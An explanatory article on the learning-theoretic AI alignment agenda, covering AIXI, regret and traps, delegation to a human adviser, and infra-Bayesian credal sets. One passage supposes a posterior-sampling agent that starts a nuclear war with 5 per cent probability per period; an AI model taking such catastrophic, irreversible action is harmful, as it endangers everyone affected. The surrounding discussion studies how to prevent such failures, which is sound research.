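# The learning-theoretic approach to AI alignment, and how it treats physical and logical uncertainty

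## What the programme sets out to do

The learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda is a research programme in mathematics and theoretical computer science. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what people want. The programme approaches this problem by developing a general theory of intelligent agents, which covers what an agent is, what it can learn and how fast, and what it means for two agents to share goals. Vanessa Kosoy first described the programme in 2018 and restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She hopes such a theory will let people prove that an AI design is aligned, or at least state this as a precise and well-supported conjecture, under assumptions they can check.

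Kosoy uses "agent" broadly. In an interview with Will Petillo, she described an agent as a system that has particular goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is in, and uses those models to make long-term plans. Humans fit this description, and aliens would too. She wants the theory to cover humans because one of its uses would be to specify precisely how an AI could learn a person's values. She leaves aside AI systems that are not agents because the catastrophes she worries about come from systems that model the world well and plan towards the wrong goal, and because the remedy she has in mind is a system that does the same with the right goal.

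### The case for theory

Kosoy's first reason for wanting a mathematical theory is that it would allow researchers to prove claims about safety. She told Petillo that disputes over whether a design is safe currently come down to informal philosophical argument, in which any step may be wrong or may hide an assumption. A proof would leave only the assumptions of the model open to doubt. She compares this with cryptography, where researchers prove that a protocol is secure provided that certain computational problems are hard. Most of those hardness assumptions are also unproven, though there is a great deal of evidence for them. A secure protocol does not protect a user who picks a birthday as a password, and someone would similarly have to verify that a real AI system meets the conditions of the theorem.

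The comparison is weakest at that last step. A hardness assumption concerns a mathematical problem that many capable people have tried and failed to solve efficiently. Some of the assumptions behind an alignment theorem would concern human minds and the physical world, and Kosoy accepts that checking them may take physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. A proof's value therefore depends on whether its assumptions are easier to check than the design itself.

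Her second reason is that measurements of existing systems are not enough to predict how later ones will behave. Researchers may fit a trend to existing systems and miss a later sharp change in behaviour, or developers may switch to algorithms to which the trend never applied. Petillo raised the alternative of collecting data on current systems, building theories from the patterns, and revising them when they fail. Kosoy answered that the revision may come too late if the failure is a catastrophe. She added that algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study them before anyone has data, which physicists cannot do with an unknown phenomenon. She also wants experiments, but thinks theory has fallen behind.

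The third reason is more modest. Kosoy expects a theory of agents to give alignment researchers concepts that help them reason better, just as the concepts of heat, work, temperature and entropy help people reason better about engines, even without calculating anything.

The programme does not depend on replacing today's methods. Nobody fully understands why deep learning (the training of large neural networks) works, but Kosoy sees three ways her theory could still matter to it. Other researchers may develop a theory of deep learning that connects with hers. Her theory may lead to new algorithms that people understand from the start. If neither happens, engineers could design by analogy, as they did with deep Q-learning, a neural-network method modelled on a simpler algorithm that has a mathematical theory.

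*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains how the programme's technical problems relate to alignment. Kosoy argues that every fundamental question about agency bears on it. If nobody can explain some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI that lacks that aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, dangerous AI systems. An AI that has it is probably unaligned, because its designers do not know how or why it has that aspect. Alignment is a small target, and a significant unexplained factor is likely to make them miss.

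Both halves of the dilemma are claims about what is probably true. The first assumes that a useful AI has to be a general and very capable agent, since a weaker system would not remove the danger from others. The second assumes that building something without understanding how it works usually gives a bad result. This is more disputable, since engineers have often made things work before anyone could explain them. Kosoy would reply that most possible goals are nothing like human ones, so an AI is unlikely to end up with the right goals by luck. A reader who thinks that training on human data already brings a system close to human values will find the dilemma much less pressing. Kosoy grants that such data help, but she doubts that the effect lasts when a system has to plan far beyond its training examples.

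### The parts of an ideal agent

The programme starts from Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an existing model of a perfect agent, and aims to identify what the model lacks. AIXI has few parts, and most of them recur throughout the subject.

The programme uses the setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies action over time. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment is formally a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the same history. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers possible, and a prior, the weights it gives them before observing anything.

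Bayesian updating then changes the weights as observations come in:

new weight of h = (old weight of h × probability h gave to what happened) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts events better than other hypotheses do. The agent chooses actions based on their expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is (in reinforcement learning, usually the total reward), and expected utility is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

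Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each press pays either one coin or nothing. The right button pays half the time, and the agent knows this. Under hypothesis A, the left button pays one time in five, and under hypothesis B, it pays four times in five. The agent starts with weight 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B, so a left press is worth 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.4 coins on average, against 0.5 for a right press. If the agent has only one press, it should press right. If it presses left anyway and gets a coin, the weight on B rises to 2/3, and the next left press is worth 0.6 coins on average.

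That possibility changes the best plan when there are more presses to come. With four presses, an agent that starts on the left and then follows the evidence collects about 2.05 coins on average, while one that stays on the right collects 2. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected utility under the prior over the whole period. It explores whenever the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it, so curiosity doesn't have to be added separately.

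The example leaves open where the weights came from. For a general agent, they usually come from Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence at the outset. The Solomonoff prior makes this principle precise. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a fixed universal computer can run, and each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. In the button example, B would be one bit longer than A. The prior gives some weight to every computable world.

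AIXI is the agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy for the Solomonoff prior. If w(h) is the weight of environment h, and V(π, h) the expected total reward that policy π collects there, AIXI uses the policy that maximizes

Σ w(h) · V(π, h), summed over all h.

Kosoy calls AIXI perfect only in the sense that, its problems aside, it is the most powerful agent one can imagine. She told Petillo that it would be "very, very, very not safe", because nothing in its construction makes its rewards match what humans care about.

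### Five gaps in AIXI

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* organizes the foundational half of the programme around five shortcomings of this model.

1. Computational limits: no algorithm can implement AIXI, since some of the programs in its prior never halt and no general method can pick them out, and capping the programs' resources usually gives an agent that is computable but still hopelessly slow.
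2. Guarantees for each environment: AIXI does best on average over its prior, which is no promise about the one universe it actually inhabits.
3. Values over unobserved things: AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, whereas a person can care how many people suffer from malaria without ever seeing them.
4. The privileged observer: AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis in terms of its own actions and observations, while physicists look for simple laws of particles and fields and do not expect a simple formula for the colours that reach somebody's retina.
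5. Recognizing agents: the model defines an ideal agent once someone has supplied a utility function, but gives no way to tell which real, imperfect systems are agents or what they are after.

The second gap has led to the most mathematics. Learning theorists usually ask for a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses by not knowing the true environment from the start. AIXI satisfies no such bound over all computable environments, because some of them contain traps, which are mistakes that can't be undone.

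The fifth already had a partial answer. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by essentially the sum above, which gives AIXI the highest score. Kosoy has two objections. The first is that the score depends on which universal computer defines the prior. Most quantities in this branch of mathematics have the same dependence, but theorems usually limit it, and no useful theorem does so for this measure. The second is that the measure assumes the system's goal is a reward received through one of its observation channels. Inferring the goal from behaviour is also difficult, because for any policy there is a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. By that standard a stone is a perfect agent, so a theory of real agents needs a way to rule out such answers.

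### Why expected utility is not a sixth gap

Kosoy discusses the maximization of expected utility as a "nonproblem", though many critics of AIXI-like models would put it first among those models' problems.

The usual defence of expected utility rests on coherence theorems, the best known of which is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. These theorems show that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few natural conditions will choose as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function. Opponents usually attack one of the conditions. Kosoy thinks this misses the point, because she takes the theorems as evidence that the concept is a good one and never expected a watertight proof. She gives more weight to what people have built with expected utility, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She starts with plausible assumptions, develops the theory,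 and judges the assumptions by how rich and useful the result is.

Another common objection is that humans have no utility function, as experiments in behavioural economics seem to show. Kosoy suspects that much of that research would not replicate. She also points out that people recognize irrational behaviour as irrational and tend to act differently once they learn of it. This suggests to her that the lapses come from limited computation, limited information or noise rather than from the preferences themselves. The argument works for mistakes that people would correct, but it is much weaker when someone understands the supposed error and stands by the choice.

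Kosoy is open to alternatives to expected utility maximization. She asks critics for one that is demonstrably better, or for a concrete problem that expected utility cannot solve, and she lists three useful departures that came out of work on concrete problems. In infra-Bayesianism, the programme's own theory of imprecise beliefs, an agent maximizes its worst-case expected utility over a set of probability distributions. In Jessica Taylor's quantilization, the agent chooses at random from the top fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of several parties' expected utilities. One can rewrite the infra-Bayesian rule as a game against an adversary in which both players maximize expected utility in the ordinary way, and Kosoy regards quantilization and Nash bargaining as special cases of infra-Bayesianism.

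### People, money and training

Kosoy took a degree in mathematics and then worked for years on algorithms, mostly in computer vision. She told Petillo that she came across papers on general AI by Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber by chance, and began to write up her own ideas on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations to work on existential risk from AI, began to fund the research, and later support from the Long-Term Future Fund allowed her to do it full time. MIRI has since turned to outreach and policy because it believes too little time remains to develop the theory. Kosoy, who at the time of the interview expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, replied that a successful policy campaign would only provide more time, and that the best way to use that time is to work on theory.

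The programme gained institutional support in April 2022, when Kosoy announced that the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a new Israeli charity under David Manheim, would hire a researcher to join her, using a grant from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme. According to the EA Forum entry *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, last edited in May 2024, ALTER returned most of the $320,000 it had received from the Future Fund, and Lightspeed Grants gave it $316,900 for learning-theoretic work.

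In the 2023 restatement, Kosoy wrote that the programme had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole approach, that most of the work still lay ahead, and that she could not say whether a solution would come in time. She wanted more researchers and argued that the open problems could be worked on in parallel. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with established researchers, later offered a track with Kosoy as mentor, described in MATS's *Agent Foundations*. Kosoy has also posted the lectures she gave to her MATS scholars in the Winter 2024 cohort. Gergely Szücs and Alex Flint organized a separate series on statistical learning theory, with homework. In February 2025 Kosoy asked who might join a mentorship programme devoted to the agenda, but that call has closed.

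The research is still the work of a handful of people. Kosoy says she does the same research in all three of her positions, as research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), director of AI research at ALTER, and doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her undated appeal on the funding site Manifund, describes CORAL as a team of two, consisting of Kosoy and Alex Appel, who also writes as Diffractor. The appeal sought money to hire a third researcher but raised nothing. CORAL was then mainly studying learning that exploits the way the world divides into parts, agents that reason about their own computations, and settings with several agents.

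According to the same appeal, the work had cost about $400,000 over the previous year. The money came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, puts the programme at three full-time researchers and names Szücs alongside Kosoy and Appel. It also lists two funders that the appeal does not mention, the UK AI Security Institute and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The appeal covers only one year, so both lists may be right.

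## Learning guarantees and irreversible mistakes

To define regret exactly, let V(π, h, T) be the expected total reward that policy π collects in environment h over T steps, where T is the horizon. Then

regret(π, h, T) = max V(π′, h, T) − V(π, h, T), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, regret lies between 0 and T. Regret grows in proportion to T if the agent never improves and loses about the same amount at each step, but more slowly than T if the agent learns and loses less and less per step. A hypothesis class is learnable if an agent can achieve this slower growth in every environment in the class. Kosoy lets the policy depend on T, so that an agent with more time can explore more.

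In the coin machine example, a right press earns 0.5 coins on average, and a left press earns 0.2 under hypothesis A or 0.8 under B. An agent that always presses right loses 0.3 coins per press under B, or 300 coins in 1,000 presses. It could instead try the left button 40 times and then keep to whichever button looks better. The trial costs 12 coins under A, and the chance that it leaves the agent with the worse button is below one in a thousand, so expected regret is at most about 12 coins under either hypothesis. With a million presses, 80 trials are enough to keep expected regret below 25 coins.

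Bayesian regret is the average of these losses, weighted by the prior:

Σ w(h) · regret(π, h, T), summed over all h.

The best achievable reward in each environment does not depend on what the agent does, so minimizing Bayesian regret is the same as maximizing expected utility. Regret is never negative, so the regret in an environment h is at most the Bayesian regret divided by h's prior weight, w(h). A Bayes-optimal agent therefore learns any finite class that is learnable. The problem is that some classes cannot be learned by any agent.

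### Why Kosoy wants more than a good average

A frequentist guarantee is one that holds in every environment in a given class. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues for requiring such guarantees partly on the basis of what it means to learn. An agent has learned a fact when it behaves as well as possible given that fact, so learning which hypothesis is true means converging on the best behaviour for that hypothesis. Designers could use a theory of such guarantees to work out what an agent can learn and how much data it needs. If they want an AI to learn a person's values, they need to know that the available information is sufficient and that the learning will not take too long.

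Kosoy also argues that good average performance across possible universes does not explain why a Bayes-optimal algorithm should do well in ours, or why algorithms that do well here should be Bayes-optimal. Her remaining argument is that evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and running away from lions, yet humans can also write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligence comes with some guarantee across environments. The hint is weak because all these tasks involve the same physics, so humans could be versatile in our universe and still fail in most others.

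In her 2018 essay on the programme, Kosoy described another way the guarantee matters to alignment. If the reward function expresses what people want, a bound on regret also limits how far the agent falls short of that.

### Two buttons and no second chance

Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons at the start. In environment X, button A leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and button B leads to a bad state that gives a reward of 0. In environment Y, the buttons are swapped. The agent can never leave the state it enters, and it observes nothing beforehand that distinguishes the two environments.

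Any policy presses A with some probability p. In X the best policy collects T and this one collects pT on average, so its regret is (1 − p)T. In Y its regret is pT. The two regrets add to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives a regret of exactly T/2 in both, and no amount of intelligence or computing power can guarantee less. So a class that contains both X and Y is not learnable. The class of all computable environments contains both, which is why AIXI has no regret bound over it.

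A prior determines which button the agent should press but does not remove the problem. If the prior gives X a weight of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent presses A and has a Bayesian regret of 0.1T. If it is actually in Y, it loses all the reward it could have earned.

The wrong button is a trap. Kosoy's definition covers only the loss of long-term value that the agent could have kept, so an end that no policy can avoid, such as the heat death of the universe, causes no regret. The definition also depends on how one divides uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose a fair coin inside a single environment decides which button is good. There is now only one hypothesis, and no policy has an expected return above T/2. Every policy therefore has zero regret, even though the agent still ends up in the bad state half the time.

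Traps make planning harder as well. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy when there are traps is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. The problem is NP-hard even with only a few deterministic hypotheses. Other agents add to the difficulty because they remember past actions and usually cannot be made to forget them.

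*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two ways that most earlier theorems avoid the problem. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or judge the agent only against what was still achievable when the current episode began. Under this last standard, an agent that permanently damages itself in episode 3 incurs no regret in episode 4 for what it can no longer achieve. Algorithms designed to meet this standard in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying things at random. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a robot surgeon or an expensive spacecraft when no simulation is accurate enough to train in.

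### A password that takes 2ⁿ steps to learn

Ruling out traps does not ensure that an agent learns quickly. Suppose a terminal accepts an n-bit password, and the agent types one bit per step. After n bits, the correct password opens a state that pays 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there, and a wrong one returns the agent to the start. Everything else pays 0.

Every mistake is reversible, and an agent that tries each password in turn eventually finds the right one, so the class of all such terminals is learnable. But each wrong attempt rules out only one password. If all 2ⁿ passwords are equally likely, the agent needs about 2ⁿ/2 attempts on average, each taking n keystrokes. With n = 20, that is more than ten million keystrokes.

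The environment is nevertheless very simple. Its shortest description consists of the terminal's rules, which are the same for every password, plus n bits for the password. Its diameter, the most steps an informed agent would need to get from any state to any other, is below 2n. One might have hoped for a regret bound that grows as a fixed power of the description length and the diameter, and more slowly than T. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had proved a similar bound for bandits, environments without lasting states, like the coin machine. Their bound grows with the square root of the amount of information to be learned.

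The password example rules out such a bound. After T = 2ⁿ steps the agent has made at most 2ⁿ/n attempts, so its chance of having found the password is at most 1/n, and its average regret is nearly T. The bound would limit regret to a power of n multiplied by something like 2 to the power 0.9n, which is far smaller than 2ⁿ for large n.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes changing the guarantee, since no agent could do better. A password is random, so an agent can find it only by brute force, whereas the terminal's rules have a structure that an agent can discover. Algorithmic statistics, the study of regularity in individual strings, offers a way to separate the two. One describes the environment as a program plus an input, making the program as short as possible while keeping the total length close to the minimum. The program's length measures the structure, and the input holds the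 random remainder. Kosoy hopes for a bound that treats the two quantities separately, so that a slow search for a password does not count as a failure to learn structure. She presented this as a research direction and had not proved such a bound.

### Should the theory assume a forgiving world?

The two-button example shows that any theory of intelligence must lack some desirable property. In the comments on the 2018 essay, Kosoy and a critic who preferred an agent closer to AIXI debated which property to give up.

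Kosoy wanted to keep asymptotic optimality, the requirement that regret per step go to zero as the horizon grows, but restrict the environments it applies to. She suggested in her essay that humanity has avoided traps mainly because it lives in a fairly favourable environment. A small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. Human history would then be roughly like episodic learning, with each life as an episode.

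The critic replied that people avoid traps by thinking, and gave two examples. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Dealing with them took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could work out alone in a lifetime. The second example was nuclear war, which nobody can explore by trial and error, because that would mean starting wars to test theories of deterrence.

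Kosoy answered that "learning" in her sense implies only that the environment is unknown at first, and that the agent could reason in any way. Each generation can also use what earlier ones found out. She thought we can learn little from CFCs about dangers that people have to handle correctly the first time, because CFCs did not let a small group destroy humanity and, as far as she knew, governments acted only after some damage was visible. She also thought people already know enough to see that nuclear war is a bad idea. She wanted to describe mathematically the environments in which an agent can always learn enough about a trap before reaching it. In one version, there is a series of increasingly powerful learners, such as evolution, then humanity, then individuals or small groups, and each can explore fairly safely because of what the previous one discovered.

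The critic then asked about an agent that is 95 per cent sure that nuclear war is bad. Posterior sampling, a standard learning method, picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for one period. If the agent gives a 5 per cent chance that nuclear war is good, perhaps because it would destroy other dangerous technology, it starts a war with 5 per cent probability in each period. If its beliefs don't change, the chance of at least one war over ten periods is about 40 per cent.

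Kosoy expected a suitable agent to drop the pro-war hypothesis first, because its initial peaceful policy would do badly if that hypothesis were true. This is the least convincing part of her case, because the agent would be giving up a hypothesis for being inconvenient, without any evidence against it. When she sketched a prior that favours environments where the agent can learn successfully, the critic called it a hack that assumes a favourable world, and wanted the optimism to come from specific facts about how the world works.

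The critic proposed giving up asymptotic optimality for decisions that affect a whole civilization. The agent would do the best it can according to a well-chosen prior, with no guarantee across a broad class of environments. On this view, neither button environment needs to be ruled out, because an agent sometimes does face a gamble.

Kosoy objected that a simple prior can produce what she calls Bayesian paranoia. An agent that thinks raising its left arm could plausibly send it to hell never raises the arm, so it never learns that the fear was baseless. Early experimenters with electricity and chemistry could not have proved that their work would not destroy the world, and they were right to go ahead. She also thought it could not be a coincidence that intelligent agents do well in our universe. The critic said that evolution explains this, since it tries many priors and keeps those that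 work, but granted that we still need to explain why there is a simple prior that works for agents with limited computing power.

Both sides accepted that the theory needs some assumption about the world. They disagreed about whether it belongs in a theorem, as a condition on the environments, or in the agent's prior. Kosoy recognized that her condition might amount to no more than assuming that the prior is learnable, since whether an agent can learn about traps in time depends on its whole prior. The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Kosoy noted that in billions of years evolution never produced a gene that wiped out all life, and the critic replied that most species have gone extinct. Life's survival so far is weak evidence because nobody would be here to discuss the question if life had died out.

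### Handing risky choices to an adviser

In delegative reinforcement learning, an agent can learn about traps from an adviser, typically a human, who already knows where they are. At each step, the agent either acts or lets the adviser act in its place. When it delegates, it sees which action the adviser took and what state followed.

Kosoy proves a regret bound for this arrangement in Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent has N hypotheses, and each one describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. The adviser has to meet two conditions in every state:

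- it never takes an action that gives up long-term value;
- it takes a long-term optimal action with a probability greater than some positive number ε.

The agent uses a form of posterior sampling. It picks a hypothesis, finds the best action according to that hypothesis, and checks whether every hypothesis still under consideration gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because the adviser never enters traps. If not, it delegates to the adviser. It also discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η, so that a very unlikely hypothesis can't block an action indefinitely.

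In the two-button example, suppose the agent has an adviser who knows which button is good. The agent picks hypothesis X and wants to press A. Under hypothesis Y the adviser would never press A, so the agent delegates to the adviser. The adviser presses A, so the weight of Y drops to zero, and the agent has lost nothing.

In general, the agent delegates only when its hypotheses leave it unsure whether its next step is safe. Each time, watching the adviser gives it an amount of information at least proportional to ηε. It starts with ln N units of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

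The theorem uses discounting in place of a fixed horizon. A reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, with γ slightly below 1, so the agent cares about roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Once H is large enough, total regret in every one of the N environments is below

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · H^(3/4).

Here C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t measures how damaging recoverable mistakes are. Regret grows more slowly than H, so the agent learns even though the environments may contain traps. With high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than H^(1/4). If H becomes 10,000 times larger, the bound on regret grows by a factor of 1,000 and the bound on delegations by a factor of 10.

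Delegating every step would not achieve this. If all actions are safe, even an adviser who acts at random meets both conditions, and an agent that always deferred to such an adviser would have regret proportional to H. The theorem's agent ends up performing far better than the adviser, but it may still discard the true hypothesis by bad luck and then enter a trap. This becomes less likely as H grows.

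The conditions are demanding. There must be finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, the designer has to tune the algorithm to the chosen γ, and the true environment and adviser must be among the hypotheses (learning theorists call the opposite case nonrealizable). The adviser has to be ready to act at any moment, which is unrealistic for a fast machine. The adviser must also have exactly zero chance of stepping into a trap, a standard no human meets. Kosoy's 2018 essay listed several of these conditions as things to improve, for example by tolerating a low rate of errors by the adviser.

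A commenter on the essay asked why anyone should expect such an adviser to exist. If an AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and hands control to someone who does not understand reactors, that person may well cause a disaster. Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning, which the theory would treat as part of the environment. An adviser would not start on a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so the AI, which takes only actions that the adviser might take, would have to write the explanation before going ahead. She had not yet formally analysed the idea, and she accepted that where traps make testing impossible, the AI has to rely on human judgement.

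The method transfers knowledge about traps from people to machines but, as Kosoy noted in the essay, does not explain how people got that knowledge. Children learn about dangers from their parents and species inherit some caution from evolution, but the knowledge must have first come from somewhere.

### Expanding a set of safe actions

Another approach, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the Expanding Safety Envelope, lets the agent find new safe actions by itself. At the start, the agent knows at least one safe action in every state it can reach by safe actions. Trying these may reveal that other actions are safe, and trying those may reveal more.

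Suppose a robot at the edge of a frozen lake can safely measure the thickness of the ice one metre ahead. If the ice is thick enough, it can step forward and measure again, and so explore all the ice that connects safely to the shore. If something valuable lies on an island across a gap that the robot could jump but cannot test, the guarantee does not require the robot to reach it. The guarantee compares the agent with the best policy that uses only actions whose safety the agent could have discovered. This standard is less demanding than ordinary regret, and an agent can meet it without gambling.

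The approach does not help in the two-button case, where neither press is known to be safe. When the agent has a rich prior, some hypothesis will nearly always describe a hidden danger in the next step, so the agent can establish safety only approximately. Kosoy thinks that if the agent sometimes takes risky actions, any guarantee of optimality is probably computationally infeasible. She suggests a weaker guarantee that would apply once the agent's beliefs come close to a prior under which it can discover safe actions step by step. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also lists a different response to traps, in which an agent learns by running programs internally, which seldom does irreversible harm.

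## Beliefs held as sets of probabilities

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, which learning theorists call realizability. The assumption is harmless for a coin machine with two possible settings, but no agent can satisfy it when the environment is the world it lives in.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* derives this from the limits of computation. An agent can make good use of a hypothesis only if it can work out a nearly optimal policy for it, which usually requires being able to simulate it. The world contains the agent and other agents that may be more complex, so simulating it would take more computing power than the agent has. David Matolcsi (2023) describes a logical obstacle as well in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. If an agent had a complete model of a world that included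 itself, it could look up what the model predicted it would do and then do the opposite. Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI can't model a world that contains a second AIXI, because that world is uncomputable and all of AIXI's hypotheses are computable.

An agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to simulate any of them, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every network of points and lines. Under one hypothesis, the number is the size of the largest group of points in which every pair is joined by a line. Under the other, it is the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either number for large networks. But the agent can ask about a network of n points in which every pair is joined, where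 the answer is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

The reply in the thread was that such cases are contrived. A class containing an exact description of the universe would also have to be feasible to learn, and its designers would have to write it down without already knowing what the universe is like.

### What Bayesian reasoning no longer guarantees

Bayesian updating works well when the prior gives the true environment any weight. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, at least for the policy it follows. If the true environment has no weight, the agent still shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict best, but even those may predict poorly.

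Gelb illustrates this with an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and initially considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin has a fixed bias, this probability converges to it. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the probability converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best prediction any fixed bias can give.

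Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips the rule gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next eight flips are all tails. The rule then gives tails a probability of about 0.65, and the next sixteen flips are all heads. The predictions swing back and forth forever and are furthest off at the start of each run.

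Low regret across the hypothesis class doesn't ensure that the agent acts well despite its poor predictions. In an example of Matolcsi's, action a incurs no loss and action b always incurs some, whatever the agent observes. The hypotheses are all bandits, in which each observation is 0 or 1 with a probability that depends only on the current action. One policy plays b as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches permanently to a when the pattern breaks. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, so the policy plays b fewer than three times on average and its regret is negligible over a long life. In a world where the observations really do alternate, it plays b forever.

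Matolcsi grants that the example is contrived. A larger hypothesis class would rule out this particular policy, but an agent could have the same kind of blind spot for any regular sequence to which all its hypotheses assign very low probability.

The difficulty remains even if the agent must follow the Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that a long run of rewards will follow if the agent keeps taking an action that reduces its reward until a certain step. The promise is false, and another one replaces it. If nearly every hypothesis that predicts such messages also predicts that the promises are true, a Bayes-optimal agent can keep taking that action for a substantial share of its life, even though none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

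### Credal sets and the worst case

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that infra-Bayesianism began as an answer to this problem. She applied ideas from imprecise probability, a theory that had been used mostly in decision theory and economics, to reinforcement learning. An imprecise belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

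A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and distinguish it from having a probability but little confidence in it.

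The agent judges each action by its worst case:

value(a) = min E_P[U(a)], with the minimum taken over all distributions P in the credal set.

The agent then picks the action with the highest worst-case value, hence the name "maximin". One can picture an adversary, Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution for that policy.

Suppose the agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and it can place a bet that pays 1 if it calls the next flip correctly. If it bets on heads, Murphy sets the chance of heads to 0.3, so the bet is worth 0.3. If it bets on tails, Murphy sets the chance of heads to 0.6, so the bet is worth 0.4. If it lets a separate fair coin choose the side, it wins with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever the chance of heads p. No other mixture of the two bets does better in the worst case. A Bayesian who spread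 weight evenly over the interval would treat the chance of heads as 0.45 and bet on tails, expecting 0.55, but would average only 0.4 if the true chance of heads were 0.6.

The figure of 0.5 assumes that Murphy can't respond to the fair coin. If the first coin's bias may depend on how the fair coin lands, Murphy can set it to 0.3 when the agent bets on heads and 0.6 when it bets on tails, and the mixed bet is worth only (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Alex Appel and Kosoy therefore give the agent only deterministic policies and treat any random number generator as part of the environment. Their framework can then describe an agent whose generator is biased or readable by others.

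Making a set of distributions convex by adding averages of its members does not change any action's worst-case expected utility, because an action's expected utility under an average of two distributions is never below the smaller of its expected utilities under the two.

Gelb uses a betting game to show how such beliefs can protect an agent from a better predictor. Omega, an imaginary agent with great predictive powers, asks the player one of two yes-or-no questions. The answers are independent, and each is yes with probability 1/2. The player may bet yes, bet no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

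Bob, a Bayesian, has one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question. Whatever that distribution is, once Omega has asked a question, Bob assigns a probability of at least 50 per cent to either yes or no. He therefore expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the bets, and takes it. But Omega knows how Bob would answer each question and asks one he would get wrong, if there is one. Bob would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time, so he averages 1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475 dollars per round.

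Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. For any pair of bets she might plan, the set contains a distribution under which Omega picks against her, so any plan to bet has a worst-case value below zero. Declining is worth zero, so she declines.

Gelb grants that Bob could also avoid losing by supposing that his bets affect the answers, which she considers an odd picture of the world. A more natural hypothesis would be that Omega predicts his bets. The game therefore doesn't show that every Bayesian must lose, but Bob would have to think of that hypothesis and build a usable model of a predictor more powerful than himself, while Ingrid can do without such a model.

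### Laws that leave part of the world open

A credal set can also represent a regularity without describing everything else. One example is the set of all distributions over infinite sequences of bits under which every even-numbered bit is certain to be 0. This is a credal set because it is closed and the average of any two distributions in it is also in it. Under this set, a bet that pays 1 if the second bit is 0 has a worst-case value of 1, while a bet on the third bit has a worst-case value of 0 whichever side the agent takes.

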